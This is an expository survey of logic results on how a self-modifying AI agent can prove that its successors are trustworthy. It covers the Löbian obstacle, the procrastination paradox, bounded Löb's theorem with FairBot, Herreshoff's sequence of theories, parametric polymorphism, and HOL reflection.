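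Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean (2024) is a proof checker for the prover Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ kernel. When Carneiro presented it, he had begun to formalize the theory needed to verify the checker but had not finished the proof. He could not assume normalisation as an axiom, as MetaRocq does, because it fails for Lean's logic. His earlier argument for Lean's consistency uses set theory with additional axioms about very large sets, which again go beyond what Lean can prove. Even without a finished correctness proof, Lean4Lean is useful because it will probably reject a false theorem that a mistake in the C++ code lets through. However, both programs would accept a contradiction that follows from Lean's own rules.

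## An agent that must approve its successor: the Löbian obstacle

When Milawa switches to a new checker, it relies on a proof that every formula the new checker accepts is also provable in the original rules, but it does not require a proof that these formulas are true. An agent that acts on its theorems also needs assurance that they are true, because an action based on a false theorem may fail or do harm.

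In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described such an agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their agent can build a successor agent, and rewriting its own code counts as building one. They call a design "tiling" if an agent of that design approves successors of the same design, so that the pattern can repeat.

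They used proof because small risks add up. Suppose designers only tested each new version, and each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a disastrous fault. Over a thousand rewrites, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. Proofs do not add a separate risk like this at each step, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem. Proof is also more feasible for a computer chip than for most of the physical world, because a chip is highly deterministic.

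### The two agents

The first agent, A1, reasons in a theory T and follows one rule:

- Perform an action b only after proving in T that b achieves the goal G or leaves things undisturbed.

Let OK(b) stand for "b achieves G or leaves things undisturbed". A1 is considering whether to build A0, which also reasons in T and follows the same rule. A1 can read A0's code but does not know which action A0 will choose, since A0 may have more computing power or learn things A1 does not know. Before building A0, A1 must prove that building it is OK. The obvious argument is as follows.

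1. A0 will either do nothing or perform some action b.
2. If A0 does nothing, it leaves things undisturbed.
3. If A0 performs b, then A0 has proved OK(b) in T, so □OK(b).
4. If □OK(b), then OK(b).
5. So if A0 performs b, then b achieves G or leaves things undisturbed.
6. Therefore building A0 achieves G or leaves things undisturbed.

A1 can establish line 3 by examining A0's program. Line 4, the step from "A0 proved that b achieves G" to "b achieves G", is an instance of local reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance for a particular b only if T already proves OK(b).

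Since A1 does not know which b A0 will choose, it needs the general statement ∀b (□OK(b) → OK(b)), which is even harder to obtain. If T proves that every action is OK, then it proves that each particular action is OK. T also proves this fact, in the form □∀b OK(b) → ∀b □OK(b). Combined with the general statement, this gives □∀b OK(b) → ∀b OK(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves ∀b OK(b). A1 can therefore complete the argument this way only if it can prove that no possible action does harm, in which case A0's rule would be unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

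The obstacle doesn't affect A1's own actions. When A1 has a proof of OK(b), it performs b without checking whether T is sound. It needs T to be sound only when it relies on proofs it has not seen.

### The same difficulty with expected utility

The obstacle does not depend on A1's all-or-nothing goal or its lack of probabilities. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that compares actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every observation, the agent has a default action, which could be to do nothing. It also has a search program, the suggester, which it does not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action a along with a proof in T that a has at least as much expected utility as the default. If the proof is correct, the agent performs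 a; otherwise, it performs the default action.

Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its defaults. Now suppose that a replaces the agent with a new version of the same kind, which has its own suggester and defaults. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove two facts about the environment:

- The expected utility of a is the average, over everything the new version might observe next, of the value of what it then does.
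- The new defaults would do at least as well as the old ones.

The agent still has to show that whenever the new version departs from its default action, the action it takes is at least as good. The new version will have a proof of this, but the agent can rely on that proof only if it has reflection for the new version's theory. If both versions use T, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the required statement, and so approve the new version, only if T also proves that no action is worse than the new default.

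### Finite chains of trust

A1 can approve A0 if A1 reasons in a stronger theory. For example, if A1 uses T+1 and A0 uses T, line 4 follows from A1's axioms. But A0 then faces the original difficulty if it wants to build another agent that uses T. An agent that starts with T+7 can make seven such rewrites. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. They note that the theories in this chain are consistent if ZFC is consistent with an additional axiom saying that a certain very large set exists. Logicians often use this assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

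Starting at an infinite stage allows longer chains, but every chain is still finite because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. An agent that uses T+α can approve a successor that uses T+β, for any β below α whose notation it can recognise. For example, an agent at stage ω can approve a successor at stage one billion. It has to choose that number at the first rewrite, and at most a billion rewrites can follow. An agent that starts at a larger ordinal can wait longer before choosing a finite stage.

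A finite chain may be long enough in practice. A machine that rewrote itself a million times a second for a billion years would make fewer than 10²³ rewrites, so it could start with T+10²³. But each successor must reason in a weaker theory than its parent. For example, suppose an action achieves G if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A parent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence does, and so take the action, but its successor in PA cannot, even on a much faster computer. Two agents that both use T+7 also cannot rely on each other's unseen proofs, and neither can approve an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares consider the finite chain unsatisfactory, but think it may lead to something better.

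### Four forms of missing trust

Approving a successor is one of several tasks in which an agent must rely on the soundness of its theory. Weaver describes a machine M that reasons in a system S and may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. He distinguishes four situations, most adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which M seemingly ought to be able to act but cannot.

| Form of trust | What M has proved | Example |
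|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | □A, from a report | M builds an assistant that reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. |
| Reflective | □A, by its own reasoning | M has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out. |
| Reflectively coherent | ∀n □A(n) | M may run a program if it halts on every input. M proves that for each input, S proves that the program halts. |
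| Disjunctive | A ∨ □A | M proves that A is either true or provable, but does not know which. |

One can deal with the first two situations by allowing M to do, after proving □A, anything it may do after proving A. M can then act on the assistant's report without checking the proof line by line, and on a proof of A that nobody could write out. This is the rule form of reflection, which is safe if S is 1-consistent.

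The broader licence does not help in the third situation, because it would let M act on □∀n A(n) and M has only ∀n □A(n). M often proves individual cases without proving the general statement, and usually this is not puzzling. In Weaver's example, M could check for one n after another that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 consecutive 9s, without ever finding a reason why this should hold for all n. The failure is puzzling when M has proved in advance that it can prove every instance. Goodstein sequences provide an example, with PA as the system S and a program that computes their lengths.

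Cameron Freer suggested the fourth situation to Weaver. M could also accept □□A, □□□A and so on as licences to act, but A ∨ □A is not one of these, and M may be unable to prove either A or □A. Intuitively, M should be allowed to act, since either A is true or A is provable and so presumably true.

Weaver considers two more general remedies and rejects both. The first deletes every provability symbol from a sentence and lets M act on what remains. But PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent", and deleting "PA proves" leaves "if PA is consistent, then it is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent. The second adds a truth predicate. If the predicate applies only to reasoning in the original system, M can get stuck again when it learns that it can prove A using the new predicate. Weaver instead replaces provability with a different notion.

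Approving A0 can involve any of the last three forms, depending on how A0 works. Let C be the sentence "Building A0 is OK."

- Suppose A0 faces one situation that A1 can fully describe, and always stops searching after a fixed time. Whatever A0 does is then a finite computation, which T can reproduce. If A0 performs b, T proves both that it does so and that b is OK, so T proves C. If A0 does nothing, T can prove that as well. A1 can go through this reasoning without running A0 and conclude □C, so the broader licence is enough.
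- Suppose instead that A0 searches for a proof without any time limit. If it never finds one, it never acts and C is true. If it does find one, T proves C. So A1 can prove only C ∨ □C, which is the disjunctive form.
- Suppose A0 has to be ready for infinitely many possible situations, with a time limit on the search in each. A1 can prove that for each situation n, T proves that A0's response is OK, but it needs the statement that all the responses are OK. This is the reflectively coherent form.

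In the first case, A1 could in principle avoid the obstacle by running A0's program to see what it does. But A1 would then be doing A0's work itself, and the reason for building A0 may be that A1 is too slow to do that work.

### The procrastination paradox

One response to the obstacle is to add line 4 to the agent's theory as an axiom, so that the agent can trust any successor that uses the same theory. But by Löb's theorem, the resulting theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use an informal example, the procrastination paradox, to show that the problem is more than a technicality of formal proof.

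An agent wants a certain button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a proof that someone will press it later even if I don't press it then.
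3. Whatever I prove at the next step is true.
4. In either case the button eventually gets pressed, so I do not need to press it now.

The agent therefore does nothing. At the next step it is in the same situation and does nothing again, so nobody ever presses the button. At every step the agent falsely believes that it will press the button later, and its only reason is that its later self will have an equally good reason.

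The example fits the expected-utility model. Pressing the button has value 1 and is the default action, and waiting has the same value as whatever the agent does next. If the agent's theory contained reflection for itself, the agent could prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of this argument also cause trouble for two attempts to avoid the obstacle, including a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

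An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove in this way that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The finite chain also avoids the paradox. An agent that starts with T+7 and moves down one theory at each step can put off pressing the button seven times. The version that uses T then cannot justify waiting and presses it, so the earlier versions' beliefs turn out to be true. An agent that could approve endlessly many successors would need some other protection against delaying forever.

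### Objections to the model

A1 could avoid trusting A0 by asking for each proof and checking it before A0 acts. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and LCF-style provers control untrusted programs this way. This is a good solution for a parent that keeps running and supervises an assistant. It is less satisfactory for an agent that rewrites itself, because the old agent survives only as a checker inside the new one. While that checker remains, every later version can take only actions whose proofs the checker can read in full. If a later version wants to replace the checker, it faces the original problem of approving a successor.

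Alternatively, A1 could require its successor, A0, to follow the same rule. A1 would then need to prove only that A0 acts solely on proofs in T, which it can do by reading A0's code, without proving that those proofs lead to true conclusions. Milawa's fidelity claims work in much the same way. A designer who is confident that T is sound can reasonably let A1 approve successors on this basis.

The permission has two drawbacks. First, A1 approves A0 because A0 fits a description the designer chose, without proving that building A0 serves G, so A1 would have no basis for approving a better successor with a different design. Second, if A0 follows the same rule, it also has permission to build a successor of the same kind, and so does that successor. Each agent in the series could then follow the rule while doing nothing except building the next. This is harmless if the agents only have to leave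 things undisturbed, but if the goal is to press a button, they could keep putting it off, which is the procrastination problem again.

A third objection is that real AI systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they are not claiming that the Löbian obstacle will block AI, and developers can build and modify systems without solving it. Yudkowsky compared the model to a theoretical chess player with unlimited computing power. Knowing how to describe such a player is not enough to build Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but someone who could not describe the player would be confused about chess. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment. They think it is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions, at least when the agent wants very high confidence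 in some property of that code.

These replies justify studying the model, but they don't show that the obstacle affects systems whose developers rely on tests or probabilities. The procrastination paradox is better evidence that such systems can face a similar problem, because its informal version requires only that an agent trust its later reasoning.

### Agents with limited proof search

Any real agent can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols. For any particular k and φ, T proves

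□_k φ → φ.

The argument is the same as for explicit reflection, except that T may have to check every list of up to k symbols. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, so the obstacle might seem to disappear for agents with limited search.

But A1 also has limited resources, and the number of lists to check grows exponentially with k. Shorter proofs may exist, and A1 would ideally have a single argument that works for successors of every size. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that limits what such an argument can achieve. Let φ[k] be a formula in which the number k may appear.

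- Suppose that for some k₁, T proves ∀k > k₁ (□_k φ[k] → φ[k]).
- Then there is a k₂ such that for every k > k₂, φ[k] has a proof in T of at most k symbols.

If φ[k] is 0=1, the first line is essentially the consistency of T, which a consistent T cannot prove. For other sentences, Critch's theorem adds information about proof length. Suppose φ[k] says that a successor which searches proofs up to length k will choose an OK action. If A1 had a single argument for trusting all sufficiently large successors about φ[k], then for large k it could prove φ[k] directly, with a proof no longer than those the successor can find.

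The theorem also has a constructive use in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program called FairBot that can read its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it. Let φ say that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If PA proves φ, both programs will find the proofs they need and cooperate. PA can verify this, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so the two programs cooperate. Critch's theorem gives the same result for versions that search only for proofs up to length k, provided k is large enough.

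FairBot can establish □φ → φ because a proof of φ causes the programs to make φ true. A1 cannot use this argument, because a proof that an action achieves G does not cause the action to achieve it.

Critch's proof relied on several assumptions about how efficiently a theory can reason about its own proofs. One, a version of D3 with proof lengths, was that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then T has a proof, of length at most proportional to ℓ, that such a proof exists. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) removed these assumptions for a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect". They proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 instead of a proportional one. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

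Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole argument in Lean 4. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of which prove the polynomial bound. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every proof, so readers have to trust the kernel and the definitions that fix what the theorems mean, but not the models.

A1 could still look for a separate proof for each search limit n instead of a single argument for all successors. To trust everything a successor might prove in n symbols, A1 must at least be able to prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. T proves this for every particular n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that for some positive ε the proof must have at least about n^ε symbols, which does not rule out a proof shorter than n. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether there is always a proof of about n symbols.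 If there is, an agent might be able to vouch for the consistency of proofs about as long as those it can find. If every such proof has to be much longer than n symbols, each successor must have a smaller search limit than its parent, and the chain is finite again.

Duclaux and colleagues also use a self-defeating program to show that confirming a failed search can take more work than the search. The program looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. It cannot find one in a sound system, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So it defects, and the sentence "this program defects" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails would immediately show that the program defects, so that proof must also have more than k symbols, or very nearly k.

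PrudentBot has a related difficulty even with no limit on its proof search. It cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. To check the second condition, PrudentBot may have to prove that the opponent's search for a proof in PA fails. PA cannot prove this without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues say that programs with limited search can move up only to a larger search budget.

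Levine lists a related open problem. Suppose T has a proof of □P → P with k symbols, where the box has no limit on proof length. By Löb's theorem, T also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest function F, depending on k and the length of P, that always gives enough symbols for a proof of P. The answer determines how much work A1 could save by trusting a successor. If F grows slowly, A1 can prove P itself with little more work than it takes to prove that a successor would be right about P. If F grows quickly, a short proof of □P → P might let A1 rely on a successor's proof of P that is too long for A1 to find. Levine suggests starting with two explicit programs in a weak system and recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate.

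## Constructions that let trust pass down an endless line of successors

An agent that reasons in T+7 can approve a successor in T+6, but the line of successors ends at T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle and also looked for endless sequences of theories. If each theory in a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, ... has a reflection principle for the next, a parent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on forever.

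### Why the simple sequence is inconsistent

Let T_n be PA with RFN(T_(n+1)) as additional axioms, for every number n. The definition looks circular, because no last theory exists from which to build the others. The diagonal lemma permits it all the same, since the axioms of T_n contain only a description of T_(n+1). But T₀ is inconsistent, and one can see why by shifting the indices:

1. Take any proof in T₀ and raise every index in it by one, so that axioms about T₁ become axioms about T₂. The result is a proof in T₁.
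2. The sentence 0=1 contains no index, so a proof of 0=1 in T₀ becomes a proof of 0=1 in T₁. T₀ can verify this.
3. T₀ has the axiom "if T₁ proves 0=1, then 0=1".
4. From 2 and 3, T₀ proves "if T₀ proves 0=1, then 0=1". By Löb's theorem, T₀ proves 0=1.

The first line needs care because the indices are ordinary numbers, and a proof might use a fact about 1 that is false of 2. Another argument avoids rewriting proofs. Let I be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves I. Each T_n contains PA, so it proves that T_(n+1) is inconsistent, but by reflection it also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. Every T_n is therefore inconsistent, so I is true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □I → I, and by Löb's theorem it proves I. T₀ therefore proves both that T₁ is inconsistent and that T₁ is consistent.

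The argument works because PA can prove that the sequence never ends. Some of the orders in the short proof of Feferman's completeness theorem also descend forever, but PA cannot prove that they do. Herreshoff's repair likewise uses a sequence that PA cannot prove to be endless.

### Herreshoff's repair

Herreshoff made each theory's trust in the next one depend on a condition. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. Let W_n be PA with the axiom

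ψ(n) → ρ, for each sentence ρ in RFN(W_(n+1)).

If ZF is consistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by calculation. W_n therefore proves all of RFN(W_(n+1)), and an agent that uses W_n can approve one that uses W_(n+1). If ZF were inconsistent, the sequence would be an ordinary finite chain. If m were the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, the extra axioms of W_m would add nothing to PA, so W_m would be equivalent to PA, W_(m−1) to PA+1, and W₀ to PA+m.

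The earlier contradiction does not return, because PA cannot prove that every W_n proves the consistency of the next theory. That would require PA to prove that each ψ(n) is provable. This is why ψ(n) has to concern a theory stronger than PA. If ψ(n) were instead the statement that n does not code a contradiction in PA, PA could prove that every ψ(n) is provable, by the two-case argument that also gives ∀g □A(g). PA could then prove that every theory in the sequence has reflection for the next, and all of them would be inconsistent.

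The proof that W₀ is consistent uses CT, the theory that adds a truth predicate to PA and allows it in induction. CT can reason as follows:

1. Suppose W₀ proves a false sentence. Then one of its axioms is false. The axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom has the form ψ(0) → ρ.
2. Such a conditional is false only if ψ(0) is true and ρ is false. If ρ is false, then W₁ proves some false sentence.
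3. The same reasoning applies to W₁, then to W₂, and so on. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, so ZF is consistent.

CT therefore proves "if W₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose W₀ proved 0=1. CT could verify the proof and so prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves that the arithmetical theorems of CT are true, so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So W₀ is consistent if ZF is, and the same holds for every W_n.

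The drawback of the repair is that every W_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZF) to each W_n, all the conditions ψ(n) hold in the enlarged theories, and PA proves that they do. Each enlarged theory then has reflection for W_(n+1), so it proves that W_(n+1) does not refute Con(ZF), and hence that the next enlarged theory is consistent. This is the situation that made the T_n inconsistent, so each W_n + Con(ZF) is inconsistent too, which means that W_n refutes Con(ZF).

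If ZF is consistent, then each W_n, like the theory U, is consistent but has a false theorem. No single theory in the sequence introduced the error. W₀ has the false axiom that if W₁ proves ZF inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. W₁ has the same false axiom about W₂, and so on. An agent with such a theory could do damage, because it would approve an action that was useful only if a search for a contradiction in ZF eventually succeeded.

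The agents are also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Each can prove that the next agent's proofs are right, so it leaves the button to its successor, and none of them presses it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (Demski, 2015) reports that a modified version, the "Consistency Waterfall", avoids both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle.

The successors lose some mathematics, but not much. W₀ proves that W₁ is consistent, which W₁ does not prove. But each W_n has reflection for the next theory, which contains PA, so W_n contains PA+1. The next theory also contains PA+1, so W_n contains PA+2. Repeating this argument shows that every W_n contains every PA+k. All the agents in the line can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem.

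### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, uses the same theory for every agent. It adds a constant κ to the language of PA. The constant stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. The theory, PA_κ, has the axioms of PA, with induction also for formulas that contain κ, and for every formula φ(x) the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x) with κ replaced by κ−1),

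where □ refers to provability in PA_κ itself. For example, if PA_κ proves that a bridge will stand for κ days, and κ is not 0, the axiom implies that the bridge will stand for κ−1 days.

If φ does not contain κ, the replacement changes nothing, so the axiom is that reflection holds for φ if κ > 0. PA_κ thus proves "if κ > 0, then PA_κ is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA_κ does not prove κ > 0.

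A mathematician who believes that the axioms of PA are true can show that every theorem of PA_κ is true whatever number κ stands for. She uses induction on that number:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because they all begin with "κ > 0". The other axioms belong to PA and are true as well, so all the theorems are true.
- Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n+1. If PA_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true when κ is n. When κ is n+1, κ−1 is n, so φ(x) with κ replaced by κ−1 is also true. The new axioms are therefore true when κ is n+1, and so are all the theorems.

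The second part works because □φ(x) is about whether a proof exists, and that does not depend on the value of κ.

PA_κ is also a conservative extension of PA. Given a proof in PA_κ of a sentence without κ, one can replace every κ in the proof with 0. The new axioms then become conditionals that begin with "0 > 0", and PA proves these because 0 > 0 is false, so PA proves the sentence too. With the added assumption κ > 0, PA_κ proves everything that PA+1 proves, and with κ > 1 it proves everything that PA+2 proves. In effect, κ is the length of a finite chain of trust, and the agent does not know how long the chain is.

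The agents follow this rule:

- Perform an action only after proving in PA_κ that it causes no harm in the next κ steps. If no proof turns up, shut down.

Suppose that shutting down is harmless. A parent that wants to build a successor with the same rule can reason as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to consider. So suppose κ > 0.
2. Building the successor does no harm in the present step.
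3. At the next step the successor either shuts down or performs some action b, and in that case PA_κ proves that b causes no harm in the next κ steps.
4. By the axiom, b causes no harm in the κ−1 steps after the present one.
5. The present step and the following κ−1 steps make κ steps. So building the successor causes no harm in the next κ steps.

At line 4, the parent derives a slightly weaker statement than the one the successor has proved. That is still enough, because one of the parent's own κ steps has passed by the time the successor acts.

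Take κ to be 3, and suppose that an agent A acts at step 1 by building B, which acts at step 2 by building C, which in turn builds D. Each agent has a proof about the next κ steps:

| Agent | Steps covered by its own proof | Steps for which A's argument relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 2 to 4 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 to 6 | none |

A relies on B's proof with 2 in place of κ, on C's with 1, and on D's with 0. If κ could only be 3, A would have no assurance about step 4. But the agents never use the number 3 in their proofs, so A's proof also holds when κ is a million, and then it covers a million steps.

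A mathematician outside the system can therefore conclude that no harm ever happens. Any harm would happen at some step m, and A's proof, with κ equal to m, rules that out. A cannot draw this conclusion itself. Normally, a proof about an arbitrary number shows that the result holds for all numbers, but κ is not arbitrary in PA_κ, because some of the axioms mention it. "No harm ever happens" is a sentence without κ, so PA_κ proves it only if PA does, and the Löbian obstacle keeps PA from proving it.

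The conclusion depends on the fact that harm shows up after finitely many steps, so a guarantee for every number of steps covers all of it. If the goal is to press a button eventually, no finite number of steps reveals a failure. Parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox here, as Demski notes, because an agent that has to prove "someone will press the button" can use a later agent's proof only if κ > 0. The agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it presses the button itself. For the same reason, it could not leave the task to a successor with a better method unless PA already proved that the successor would succeed.

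It is also hard to say what an agent would mean by κ. An agent that acts on "no harm for κ steps", though it cannot prove that κ is at least 1, does so because its designer made that sentence a sufficient reason to act. The designer has a good argument for this, but it is made from outside the agent's formal system.

### Model polymorphism in HOL

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar used a related idea, which they call model polymorphism, in HOL4, the prover that verified Milawa. The idea comes from *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares's report on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent.

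Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. One safe design accepts an update only if the new version is proved to behave well until the next replacement and a check shows that its replacement mechanism is unchanged. A more flexible design also accepts changes to the replacement mechanism, if the new version is proved safe as a whole. Verifying the second design requires reflection, and reflection has to work repeatedly if updated versions can keep replacing themselves in the same way.

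Fallenstein and Kumar first implemented a single use of reflection. They reason in "outer HOL" about "inner HOL", a formal description of the same logic within outer HOL. Earlier work had proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they show how to interpret the terms of inner HOL so that they have the same meaning as the corresponding terms of outer HOL. For a given sentence φ, their program builds a model with this interpretation and proves that φ holds in the model exactly when it holds outside it. Together with the earlier theorem, this gives "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The program is about 1,800 lines of ML, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

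HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, for the same reason that Harrison needed an additional axiom to prove HOL consistent in HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type μ has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal and is larger than HOL's type of individuals. A cardinal is the size of a set. It is strongly inaccessible if three things hold:

- It is uncountable.
- It is larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set.
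- One cannot reach it by combining fewer than that many sets, each of which is smaller.

A proof in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms, not this assumption. Allowing n inaccessible cardinals in inner HOL requires assuming n+1 outside it, so the chain of trust is again finite. Fallenstein and Kumar turn the length of the chain into a variable, t. Their assumption LCA(t) is roughly that μ is at the top of a series of t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. LCA(0) requires only that the individuals fit inside μ.

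Let Safe(t, v) mean that the system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The initial system v₀ installs an update v only with a proof in HOL of

∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

The reflection principle here is that if HOL proves the sentence above, then ∀t (LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v)). Its assumption is one level stronger than the one in the proved sentence. But v₀ is safe for t+1 updates exactly when every update it accepts is safe for t updates, so LCA(t+1) implies that v₀ is safe for t+1 updates. Once Safe(0, v₀) is verified, which covers everything except the replacement mechanism, this gives ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀)), the same sentence that v₀ requires of its updates. The extra level in the assumption is offset by the update that has already happened, much as κ−1 was enough for the parent in PA_κ. HOL can repeat the argument inside the proofs that v₀ checks.

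Concluding unconditionally that v₀ is safe requires assuming LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this assumption holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which has as many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it as it has elements. They say that assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists is much more than the argument needs, though set theorists often study this assumption. Trusting a parametric polymorphism proof requires only believing that PA is sound, a far weaker assumption, but HOL can describe software and much of ordinary mathematics more conveniently than PA can.

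Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principles, including the one with LCA, but not the operating system, and they left a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work. They also proposed an extensible version of HOL. In Milawa, a new checker may accept only what the original rules could prove. The extensible HOL would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would allow checkers with stronger rules.

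### A game with chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, proposes a simpler test. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. X can find out whether any given sentence is provable in PA, so limits on search don't matter.

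Some programs win easily. One accepts chocolate and refuses every successor, which is too restrictive. Another accepts only programs whose source code is identical to its own, so even a harmless edit disqualifies a successor. A third accepts any program Y that PA proves is a winner, but it cannot accept itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

Two FairBots cooperate because each looks for a proof about the other, which suggests a better rule for the chocolate game. X could accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X would then accept itself, but it would also accept every program that refuses chocolate. Let A be the sentence "X accepts Y".

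1. If X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner, by definition. So PA proves that A implies "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".
2. By D1 and D2, PA proves that □A implies □(if X is a winner, then Y is a winner).
3. The right-hand side is X's condition for accepting Y, so PA proves □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. So X accepts Y, whatever Y is.

Under the post's better rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X, meaning that for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts itself, because the condition is trivially true when Y is X. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

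X wins, by induction on the number of steps. It never refuses chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, the successors it accepts cannot lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two steps. Then its successors cannot lose in two steps, and so on. This rule avoids the collapse of the earlier one. If X accepts Y and cannot lose within n+1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps. This is one step short of X's condition, so line 1 of the Löbian argument fails.

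X cannot prove in PA that it is a winner. Such a proof would show that X never accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and therefore that a certain sentence is unprovable in PA. But a consistent theory like PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in it. X's rule works because it requires only a comparison between X and Y.

A reader named Wei suggested another rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. The post's author found a program that passes the "no fewer steps" rule but not this one, so the two rules are not equivalent.

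### Proving that proofs will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) returns to the third simple winner, which accepts only provable winners, and changes what has to be proved. Payor calls a program good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only good successors. A program that accepts Y when T proves "Y is good" cannot accept itself, because T would have to prove that every provably good program is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, T would then be proving its own consistency.

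Payor replaces "good" with a weaker property, here called good*:

- X is good* if it says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good*.

The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma permits it. Let B be the program that always says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. Then B is good* if, for every Y, whenever T proves that Y is good*, T proves that Y is good*. This is trivially true and T can prove it, so B accepts itself.

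If T is sound, a good* program is also a winner. It says yes to chocolate, and any successor it accepts is provably good*, so that successor is good* and says yes too. The same argument applies to every later successor. Payor also uses Löb's theorem to show that B accepts every program that T proves to be good in the original sense. A commenter worried that different constructions of the self-referential definition might give programs that reject one another, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

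B does reject some harmless programs, such as one that accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is good*. To accept this program, B would have to prove that whenever T proves that a proof of Y's being good* exists, the proof does exist, and for that it would need to trust T. Payor describes the change as brittle and specific to this problem, and says another contributor had proposed the idea about 13 years earlier.

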